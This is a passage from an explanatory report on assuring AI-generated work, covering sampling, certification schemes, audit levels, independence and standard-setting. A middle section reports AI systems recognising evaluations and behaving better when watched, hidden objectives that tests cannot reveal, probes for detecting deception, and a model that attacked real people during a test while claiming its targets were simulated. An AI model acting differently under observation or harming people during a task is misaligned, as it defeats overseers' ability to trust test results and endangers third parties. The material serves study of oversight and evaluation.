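Auditors rely much more on certification in the FRC's contract-review example. The tool scores each contract for the risk that the company has misstated revenue from it, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Because nobody reviews the scores one by one, the FRC treats the tool's performance in tests as a good proxy for its performance in use.

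The firm starts with the assurance it needs on revenue, allows for what other procedures will contribute, and works out how well the tool must identify risky contracts. If the tool does less well in tests, the firm can lower the threshold so that auditors test more contracts.

Auditors are also told to watch for signs that the tool is sorting contracts badly. This is a weak safeguard against missed contracts, because auditors mostly see the ones the tool selected. Randomly testing a few of the contracts it did not select would work better.

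### What a good test result implies about one report

Suppose a provider has the consultancy's system write 59 test reports and checks the 100 most important claims in each, which takes about 490 hours. If all the claims are right, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such reports contain an error in an important claim. Checking 100 claims in each of the year's 300 reports would take 2,500 hours.

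The result is more useful to the consultancy, or to a client that buys many reports, than to the pension fund, which has bought one. Nearly 15 of the year's 300 reports could still contain an important error, and no one can tell from the result which ones. The result also applies only to reports like those in the test.

Evidence about the system can still reduce the number of claims the provider has to check in the fund's report. Under the planning formula, a provider that doesn't rely on the consultancy's controls needs to check 299 claims, and one that relies on them to stop half of all material errors needs to check 230. If tests with planted errors support a figure of 80 per cent, the number falls to 138. It falls to 69 at 90 per cent and to zero at 95 per cent.

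The provider should check some claims directly even if the controls performed well in testing. The planted errors may have been easier to catch than real ones, and an editor in a hurry may skip a control that worked perfectly during the test. For company accounts, the IAASB's ISA 330 requires some direct testing of every material type of transaction and balance, however low the auditor thinks the risk is. Direct checks can also reveal that the provider was wrong about the controls. If it expected almost no errors and finds six in 69 claims, it needs to reconsider the whole plan.

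### Certificates and reports on controls

Several existing schemes examine AI systems or the organizations that run them, but their results mean quite different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations against it. Accounting firms have begun to offer this certification. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports the accreditation of one such firm in the United States. A certificate shows that an organization's management system meets the standard, but it doesn't specify "limited" or "reasonable" assurance.

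A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, giving reasonable assurance under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* explains that a Type 1 report covers controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period, typically several months. Type 2 is more useful to the fund because a documented control may not operate every week.

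The criteria for SOC 2 cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only processing integrity comes close to covering whether output is correct, and a company may leave it out. A system that invents sources could therefore still have a clean SOC 2 report if it protects clients' data well. The AICPA is updating the criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

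In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 examines the controls around a system and AIUC-1 adds tests of how the system behaves. But an accountant's opinion differs from a certificate, so readers should check which parts of the package the opinion covers.

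For an earlier AIUC-1 certification, KPMG (2026) put its aIQ Capture platform through more than 900 technical tests, covering hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and attacks that hide instructions in the input, among other things. Because the tests have to cover many kinds of failure, each kind gets only a fraction of them. If 150 concerned hallucinations and a system passed them all, the provider would have 95 per cent confidence that the system hallucinates in fewer than 2 per cent of similar cases. A rate just below 2 per cent could still mean dozens of invented facts in a report with 2,000 claims.

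Kim and colleagues take a broader approach in their prototype for third-party assurance. The assessor interviews everyone from the organization's leaders to the people affected by the system, and collects data, code and documents. For each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use, the assessor grades both the process and its outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The whole system then gets one of four ratings:

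1. The assessor didn't have enough access to evaluate it.
2. It falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

These ratings borrow language from financial auditing, but ratings 2 to 4 grade how good the system is, whereas an assurance level describes how strong the evidence is. For example, an accountant can have reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are badly wrong. A rating of 4 based on thin evidence would look better to the fund than a rating of 2 based on excellent evidence, although the rating of 2 is more trustworthy.

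Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Interviews revealed problems that a test of outputs could have missed. For example, the document tool existed partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. But the pilots didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the part of the method that examines processes much better than the part that examines outcomes.

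### The four AI Assurance Levels

Unlike those ratings, the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade the strength of the evidence. The researchers point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The table shows how the levels differ.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
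|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the system and a little inside information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of training records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
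| 3: high | Several years; full access to the models and authority to examine anything | The auditors can see all major training runs, and found none that the company had hidden | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams and inspections of hardware | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

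Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit about $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These prices may suit a leading AI developer, but they are probably too high for a consultancy that wants to reassure one pension fund.

The paper notes that other industries use limited and reasonable assurance, and it calls its own lowest level "limited". The name fits fairly well, because the example conclusion is in negative form, like an accountant's limited assurance conclusion, and the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper acknowledges that some standards in other fields wouldn't count such a short engagement as an audit.

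It isn't obvious where reasonable assurance would fall among the four levels. Level 2 resembles it because auditors gather most of their evidence directly. But auditors at this level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, whereas financial auditors seek reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material fraud. Level 3 is closer on that point. Level 4 goes beyond the accountants' scale and takes some of its methods from the verification of arms control treaties.

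Brundage and colleagues are also stricter than the FRC about changes to a system. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically if any of these changes materially. This would suit the consultancy's system because readers could see whether the tested version produced the report they are reading.

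The next table compares the schemes by what they examine and what they claim.

| Scheme | What it examines | Result | Level on the accountants' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | Certificate | None stated |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that issue those certificates | Requirements that the bodies must meet | Not applicable |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | Accountant's opinion | Reasonable, for the controls |
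| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Controls, and an AI agent's behaviour in tests | Opinion and certificate | Reasonable, for the SOC 2 part |
| Prototype by Kim and colleagues | How people built and run a system, and its outcomes | One of four ratings | None; the ratings grade quality |
| AI Assurance Levels | A developer's systems, hardware and governance | Conclusion at one of four levels | The lowest is called limited |

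None of these results is a conclusion on whether a particular output is right.

### Claims that behavioural tests can't support

A behavioural test gives a system a task and examines what it does. Such tests work well for measuring, for example, how often a system misquotes a source. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of properties that are much harder to test, such as the absence of hidden objectives, which are goals a model pursues without revealing them.

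They argue that a model hiding an objective during a test can produce the same record as a model with no such objective, so no record, however long, can show which one the tester has. Tests can still show that an ability is present, and they can bound the amount of bias or error under specified conditions.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that couldn't support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access each seems to presume with the access outside evaluators routinely get. Of their seven main cases, Singapore's AI Verify came out best, because many of its requirements concern measurable properties, and California's SB 53 came out worst. The comparison is rough, because it depends partly on what access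 they think evaluators should have, and they checked only four of the 21 texts directly.

They want lawmakers to state what behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards of evidence for claims about hidden properties. They also want developers who already give outside evaluators early access to a model to let them examine its internal activity, using three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that predicts something about the model, such as whether it is being deceptive, from its internal activity.
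- Activation patching changes the activity in one part of the model to see whether its behaviour changes too.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether that training produced the feature in question.

In the pilot Seth and Sankarapu propose, an outside evaluator would reproduce all three inside a secure computing environment, against pass marks fixed in advance, and publish the result whatever it was. They think probes and smaller-scale patching are practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models.

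Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten out of every 11 flags would be false alarms. A developer could also train a model to score well on the probe. Seth and Sankarapu regard the risk of replacing one kind of fragile assurance with another as the strongest objection to their proposal. They hope that three different kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one, and if the pilot fails, they propose that governments demand less ambitious claims.

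Another weakness of the pilot is that it accepts only claims an evaluator can test on a set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". That seems to exclude the bare claim that a model has no hidden objectives, the kind of claim that motivated the paper.

The argument matters less for the energy report because most of the criteria concern things a provider can observe. It would matter if the consultancy claimed that its system never favours one energy company over another when its inputs suggest that nobody will notice.

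### Models that recognise tests

The argument has practical importance because models can often detect when someone is testing them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. More recently, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests suggest several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

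A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic's investigation of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether the model acts on it. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, signs in the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a provider needs to know the size and direction of an error before it can allow for it.

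*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Test results for these models were therefore probably too favourable.

A model's written output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised that it is being tested. IAPS notes that in AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal activity.

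When a model often suspects that it is being tested, the results are least reliable if it is less suspicious in real use. A model that suspects a test in 80 per cent of tests and 79 per cent of real jobs can barely tell the two apart, so its behaviour in tests should be fairly representative. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real jobs, good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use.

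### Why the tests are still worth running

Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence of a fault even when the model suspects that nothing is real, because a model that wrongly decides it is being tested can do real damage. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

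Good behaviour is weaker evidence, but still useful. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a harmful tendency. A model with the tendency misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it suspects one. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios, it will misbehave in about 2 per cent of all scenarios. Running 20 scenarios would then have about a 33 per cent chance of exposing the tendency, and running 100 would have an 87 per cent chance. After 100 scenarios without misbehaviour, the chance that the model has the tendency falls from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

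This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not the scenario could lead it to misbehave. If it recognises every test in which it might otherwise misbehave, 100 clean results leave the chance at 10 per cent, as Seth and Sankarapu's argument implies. Running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help, but making them more realistic might.

The problem is easier to solve for the consultancy's system, because the provider can check reports that the system has already written for paying clients. A model can't adjust its work to an unannounced check a month later. If 0.5 per cent of claims are wrong in the test reports and 1.5 per cent in the delivered ones, the provider should use the higher figure and find out why the two differ. The model may have recognised the tests, or real clients may ask harder questions.

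## Writing the conclusion and keeping the provider independent

When the provider has enough evidence on the energy report, it has to write and sign a conclusion. The pension fund will probably never see the evidence, so it depends on the conclusion's wording and on the signer having had no reason to be lenient.

### Three specimen conclusions

The IAASB requires an assurance report to state the level of assurance, the criteria, a summary of the work and the conclusion. The report must also identify the information examined and each party's responsibilities, and be dated and signed. For AI output, the provider should also name the exact version examined, because a system can rewrite a chapter in seconds. It can do this by printing the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character.

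Suppose the fund first orders only agreed-upon procedures. The result might read:

> We examined version 1 of the energy report, dated 1 June 2026 (fingerprint 7c41e9). The fund set two tests: each cited source appears in its publisher's records, and each quotation matches its source word for word. We looked up the source for each of the 2,000 claims and did not find it for 40. We compared 150 quotations with their sources, and 4 did not match. The appendix lists these cases. We did not check whether the sources support the claims or whether the report omits anything. We give no opinion or assurance conclusion. With further procedures, we might have found other matters to report.

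If the consultancy explains the missing sources, the provider can report the explanation but doesn't judge it. In a model report from *ISRS 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, the accountant finds that the amount paid differs from the contract amount for 26 of 37 contracts. The accountant reports the managers' explanation that sales tax had risen, and leaves the reader to judge the explanation.

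The consultancy then corrects the report. A provider giving limited assurance on the new version might sign this:

> We examined version 2 of the energy report, dated 15 June 2026 (fingerprint b20d57), against the five criteria in the appendix. We confirmed that every cited source exists, compared 59 randomly chosen claims with their sources, and compared the main price trends with a published index. We also read the report for contradictions and obvious omissions, and asked the consultancy how it reviews drafts. We did not test that review, recompute the figures or compile our own list of market developments. Our conclusion excludes the demand forecast. This work was less extensive than reasonable assurance requires and provides substantially less assurance. On this basis, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 2 does not meet the criteria in all material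 respects.

A provider giving reasonable assurance could sign a positive opinion:

> We examined version 2 of the energy report, dated 15 June 2026 (fingerprint b20d57), against the five criteria in the appendix. We checked all 100 claims that support the investment case and a random 263 of the other 1,900, and found no errors. We recomputed the main figures, compared the report's coverage with a list that our own analyst compiled, and confirmed that the consultancy's controls exist and are suitably designed. We did not check the remaining 1,637 claims individually, and our opinion excludes the demand forecast. In our opinion, version 2 meets the criteria in all material respects.

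The limited conclusion has the longer account of what the provider did and didn't do, as the IAASB ordinarily expects, because a provider who checked very little could also truthfully write "nothing has come to our attention". The IAASB also warns against ambiguous, overstated or embellished summaries. "Our AI verified the entire report" would be all three if the tool only compared wording.

The date on the report shows that the provider has considered events up to that day. If the regulator withdraws a tariff a week later, the provider has no duty to look for that news. But if it learns of a fact that might have changed its report had it known in time, it must respond.

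### When errors remain

The simplest remedy for an error is for the consultancy to correct it. If the consultancy refuses, or if evidence is missing, the provider has to modify its conclusion. The type of modification depends on whether the problem is pervasive, which broadly means it spreads beyond particular parts of the work, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to understanding it. The table follows the auditing standard *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, with examples from the energy report.

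| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The work is wrong | Qualified: the report meets the criteria "except for" 12 outdated tariffs in chapter 3 | Adverse: the report does not meet the criteria, because a conversion error affects prices throughout |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified: "except for the possible effects" of 120 gas prices that the provider couldn't check | Disclaimer: the provider can't reach a conclusion, because it couldn't check 1,100 of the 2,000 claims |

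A qualified conclusion is useful only if the reader can tell which parts to distrust. If the provider finds six wrong claims in a sample of 263, its best estimate is about 43 errors among the report's 1,900 claims, when the fund tolerates 20. If the report had exactly 20 errors, a sample of that size would include six or more of them only about 5 per cent of the time. The consultancy can correct the six, but nobody knows where the other 37 or so are. The fund couldn't use a conclusion qualified with "except for some claims we can't identify", so an adverse conclusion fits better, unless the consultancy checks the whole report and submits a new version.

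The consultancy can't avoid a modified conclusion with a general notice that AI-generated text may contain mistakes. Such a notice doesn't describe any specific error, and even when the preparer properly describes a material one, the IAASB requires the provider to modify its conclusion or, in some engagements, to draw readers' attention to the description.

### When the consultancy withholds records

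Suppose the consultancy refuses to share the private price database that its AI system used. The provider could follow the steps in ISA 705 for auditors whose access to evidence is limited by managers. The provider first asks the managers to reconsider. If they refuse, it tells the consultancy's board and looks for other evidence, such as prices from an exchange. If it still can't get enough evidence, and the possible errors are material but confined to one chapter, it qualifies the conclusion. If the errors could be pervasive, it withdraws where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaims a conclusion.

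If managers refuse to share records, the provider does not give an adverse conclusion, because the refusal doesn't prove that the report is wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without good reason, and they cite ISA 705 as established practice. But ISA 705 doesn't call for adverse inferences. It requires the auditor to explain in the report why the evidence was missing, which lets readers draw their own inference. That seems the better rule, since a contract may forbid the company to share a database. A refusal should still make the provider more suspicious of everything else the managers say.

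Withheld records matter only if the provider needs them. If the consultancy refuses to share the system's logs but every cited source is public, the provider can still check the energy report and may be able to give a clean conclusion. If the conclusion is about the system itself, missing logs would more often lead to a disclaimer.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts must not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. A provider that wants to give separate conclusions on separate chapters should therefore agree this with the fund at the start. Otherwise it may appear to have looked for a part on which it could give a favourable conclusion.

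### What readers think a clean conclusion means

The expectation gap is the difference between the assurance users think a clean report provides and what it actually provides. The specimen opinion gives no assurance that all 2,000 claims are true, that the market is a good investment, or that next month's report will be just as reliable, but the pension fund might infer any of these from a clean opinion.

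Researchers have studied the gap in company audits since the 1970s. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also exists for limited assurance. They recruited 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that reported beating its target for reducing water use. An independent auditor's report gave either limited or reasonable assurance on this claim. After correctly answering questions about the assurance level, participants rated from 1 to 11 how confident they were that the information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

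| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students could tell the levels of assurance apart, but they adjusted their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups' confidence hardly differed with reasonable assurance, but the students were more confident than the auditors with limited assurance.

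The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The key test gave a p-value of 0.042, but it was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.08. The auditors' ratings are also only a benchmark, since nobody knows how confident a reader ought to be. But the experiment may understate the gap among real readers, because many of them skip the assurance report.

Bhaskar and colleagues cite four earlier experiments in which investors were more confident with reasonable assurance than with limited assurance. In another experiment, on environmental and social reports, though, the level of assurance had no significant effect by itself. Readers trusted reasonable assurance more when it came from a top-tier accounting firm than when it came from a specialist consultant, but the type of provider made no difference for limited assurance.

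None of these experiments used AI-generated work, but they suggest some caution about labels for it. A badge reading "independently assured" would be a mistake because it doesn't show the level of assurance. Adding "limited" helps, but probably not enough. The limited-assurance report in the experiment stated that the work was substantially less in scope than an examination, and the students still overrated it. A concrete label, such as "59 of 2,000 claims checked; forecast not covered", might work better, though someone should test it on pension trustees first.

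According to Bhaskar and colleagues, fewer than 10 per cent of large US companies that publish sustainability reports pay for reasonable assurance, and most of those that buy any assurance choose limited assurance. If buyers of AI-generated work also choose this cheaper level, most conclusions will be of the kind that readers overrate.

### Threats to independence

A provider is independent if none of its interests or relationships compromises its judgement, and if a well-informed outsider would agree. Accountants treat the second condition as seriously as the first, because readers can't directly observe whether the provider's judgement is compromised.

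The most obvious threat to the provider's independence is that the consultancy pays it. The fee should never depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because a provider may still hope for next year's contract. Organizations that test leading AI models also have a reason to soften their findings, because they need the developers' cooperation to get access to the next model.

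A second threat arises when a provider reviews its own work. A provider that designed the consultancy's citation check will be reluctant to report that the check fails. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if the provider rewrites a wrong claim, because it then gives an opinion on its own text. It should report the error and let the consultancy rewrite the sentence.

AI also makes it possible for the same model or vendor to produce the work and check it. The system that checks the work may then make the same errors as the one that produced it. The vendor also wants its report-writing system to look good, and a provider that rents checking tools from that vendor may worry about losing access or being charged more. This conflict can exist even if the provider has no ties to the consultancy, and using a different model doesn't remove any conflict over who pays the provider. The provider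 should therefore disclose who pays it and which models and vendors it and the consultancy used.

### How payment affects judgement

Credit ratings offer some of the best evidence on how payment affects a provider's independence. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality, as one would expect if payment was the cause.

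*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

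The table sets out the main remedies, most of which Brundage and colleagues discuss, with their likely costs.

| Remedy | Why it could help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user pays | The fund wants the provider to find errors | One fund pays for a check that other readers get free |
| An insurer pays | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk | It may ignore harm that its policy doesn't cover |
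| A levy pays, and a regulator assigns the provider | The consultancy can't shop for a lenient provider | Careful firms pay too, and the assigned provider may not know the market |
| A cap on income from one client | Losing the client wouldn't ruin the provider | Hard to meet in a field with few clients |
| No consulting for clients under review | The provider never reviews its own advice | The provider gives up income and may raise its fees |
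| A waiting period between jobs at the two firms | Staff have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts are available |

Other fields typically cap the fees from any one client at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A provider that earns €2 million a year, €240,000 of it from the consultancy, would break the stricter cap and meet the looser one. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing may need a higher cap because there are so few leading developers.

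A levy can be small. If a pool checks one in ten of the consultancy's 300 reports at €15,000 each, it needs €450,000 a year, or a levy of €1,500 on each report. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because they consider the evidence on the alternatives too limited, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026. For a single report, the simplest choice is for the fund to hire the provider itself.

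### Who answers for the signature

The consultancy is responsible for the energy report, and the provider for its conclusion on the report. If that conclusion turns out to be wrong, the provider will have to rely on its file to defend its work. The IAASB requires a record that would let an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job understand what the provider did, what it found and how it reached its main judgements. *Impact of AI on Auditors*, from Australia's auditing standard setter, the AUASB, extends this to AI tools, for which the record should cover the tool's design and use, the data and assumptions, the logic applied and the output.

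A provider that hires an outside expert, such as an energy economist, remains solely responsible for the conclusion. In one of the model reports in ISRS 4400, the accountant hires a translator and states that this does not reduce the accountant's own responsibility. A provider could make the same statement about using an AI tool. Under UK guidance, the human auditor is always accountable, according to *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* reports a statement by a group of accountancy bodies that AI tools do not diminish an accountant's personal responsibility.

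A model can draft the conclusion but can't sign it. Under ISAE 3000, the signature is the name of the firm, the individual practitioner, or both. It identifies someone whom the fund can sue and a regulator can question, fine or bar from practice. A model has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. More accurate models wouldn't change this, because they still couldn't be held accountable. A company that runs a fully automated checking service might be able to sign in its own name if the standards allowed it, but the company would then be accountable for the errors.

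A human signature adds little assurance if the signer approves 50 AI-drafted conclusions a day without reading the evidence. The AUASB expects the audit partner and the firm's specialists to review a tool's design, use, results and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar concern about a lead auditor who does little more than sign a subcontractor's work, and they cite research which found that requiring lead auditors to sign financial audits improves results. A practical test is whether the signer can explain, without consulting the model, why the provider accepted the report's most doubtful claims.

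Liability can also discourage the people best placed to check. If the provider charges €30,000 and the fund loses €4 million, the possible damages are about 133 times the fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who usually have far less money than AI developers, may turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, drafted so that the developer and auditor can never both escape liability for the same harm. This protection could mean that an injured user recovers less from the auditor, and that a provider with less to lose checks less carefully.

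## Who sets the standards and how

Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice works only if somebody has written down what good practice is. The IAASB and national standard setters have done this for company accounts. An assurance provider can use the IAASB's general standard, ISAE 3000, for AI-generated work, but it contains no guidance on invented sources or on how to test a language model's output. Most newer texts on AI and assurance cover other subjects, usually the tools that auditors themselves use.

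### How the IAASB makes a standard

The revision of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, is a good example of the steps and of how long they take.

The IAASB first gathers evidence that a standard needs to change. It collects technology issues in its *Technology Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* and rates each one high, medium or low. According to the catalog, the board updates it at least twice a year and uses it to choose projects and inform the teams working on them. An entry doesn't oblige auditors to do anything.

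The IAASB must then approve a project proposal. It approved the one covering ISA 500 in December 2024, in its second attempt to revise the standard. It had already published a draft revision, and in December 2023 it discussed the comments, many of them about technology. Some respondents wanted a definition of "automated tools and techniques", and some wanted a different word from "automated". The board also heard that it was unclear whether the term covered routine calculations in Microsoft Excel. In March 2024, it put a nearly final text on hold so that it could revise ISA 500 together with ISA 330, which covers how auditors respond to risks.

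The board then publishes a draft for anyone to comment on. Accounting Today reported the new proposals in August 2026. They cover ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520 (the standard on analytical procedures), and deal with automated tools and the growing volume and variety of information available to auditors.

After considering the comments, the board votes on a final text. A separate body, the Public Interest Oversight Board, oversees this process and lists the issues it wants the IAASB to consider in each project. New Zealand's standard setter, the NZAuASB (2026), included both that list and the IAASB's technology catalog in the papers for its April 2026 meeting.

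The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) can't make anyone follow its standards. They become binding when a country adopts them, often with changes, as the UK, Ireland and Singapore have done. The United States has its own regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for audits of listed companies.

Finally, national regulators inspect samples of audit firms' work and can penalize firms that break the rules. Their inspection reports give the IAASB evidence for its next revision. According to the catalog, regulators have begun to describe good practices in these reports.

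Setting these standards takes years. The IAASB issued ISSA 5000, its standard for assurance on sustainability reports, in November 2024. According to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), it applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, about two years later. If the board approved the new ISA 500 at the end of 2027 and allowed the same delay, auditors would sign their first opinions under it in early 2031, more than seven years after the board discussed the comments on its first draft.

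### The IAASB's work on AI

The IAASB (2024) adopted a position on technology in September 2024, promising to facilitate the use of technology in audits and, where appropriate, encourage it. Its eight planned actions include removing barriers in its standards, "real or perceived", that might deter auditors from using new tools, and considering how companies' own technology affects an audit. The position describes how the board intends to write standards and imposes no duties on auditors. The board also accepts that some engagements don't need technology.

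The board's staff then looked for gaps in five standards. Two of them concern quality management, the policies and checks a firm uses to maintain the quality of its work. ISQM 1 covers the whole firm, and ISA 220 covers individual audits.

The catalog describes several ways AI makes these two standards harder to apply. Some tools are "black boxes" whose reasoning the firm can't follow. Audit teams can now buy or build their own tools without waiting for the firm to approve them. Suppliers' secrecy about how their products work is a bigger problem for small firms, because they tend to buy tools, while large firms tend to build them. Some small firms hesitate to buy tools because they want to avoid regulators' scrutiny. A small provider that rents a tool to check the energy report would have the same problem with supplier secrecy.

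In June 2025, the board began a project on how firms apply the two standards to AI. It held eight roundtables in the second half of that year, with 243 participants. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), participants thought the standards were still sound but wanted practical advice on tools that are opaque, change over time or give varying results. Some firms already certified tools in tiers, tested them repeatedly and had procedures for reporting odd behaviour. But these practices varied significantly between firms, even though firms apply principles meant to be global. Participants also expected AI agents to run whole audits eventually, and regarded human oversight as non-negotiable.

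The board decided in December 2025 to write guidance. It published an introduction and the first of four guides on 11 November 2026. Guide 1 explains what an AI-enabled tool is, the stages of its life, who is responsible for quality and how a firm can assess the risks. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* gives this schedule for the rest, which the board may still change:

| Expected date | Guide | Subject |
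|---|---|---|
| January or February 2027 | Guide 2 | What a firm should do before it deploys a tool |
| April or May 2027 | Guide 3 | Using and overseeing the tool on individual engagements |
| July or August 2027 | Guide 4, in a combined edition of the series | Monitoring the tool and fixing problems after deployment |

### Binding standards and guidance

An auditor who claims to follow the ISAs must comply with every relevant requirement, which the standards mark with the word "shall". The guides are "non-authoritative" and add no requirements. If an audit firm used an AI tool that nobody had tested, a regulator could find that the firm had breached ISQM 1, which requires appropriate technology, but couldn't penalize the firm simply for ignoring Guide 1.

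The IAASB chose guidance mainly because it is faster to write and easier to update. It also expects guidance to help firms of different sizes and to make regulators' expectations more consistent across countries. These are good reasons. The first guide appeared 11 months after the board's decision, while a new requirement might have taken until the 2030s to affect an audit.

The obvious weakness of guidance is that careless firms can ignore it. The roundtables are also less independent evidence for the decision than they seem, because the board asked for views on a question it had already provisionally answered. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream*, the project began with the working hypothesis that the existing standards, with some extra support, could be enough, though starting with a hypothesis is normal.

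The guides may matter more than their status suggests. The expert group that advises on them has 17 members, four of whom come from regulators, including the UK's FRC and the PCAOB. If inspectors come to regard the guides as normal practice, a firm that departs from them may have to explain why.

### Whether any of this covers AI-generated work

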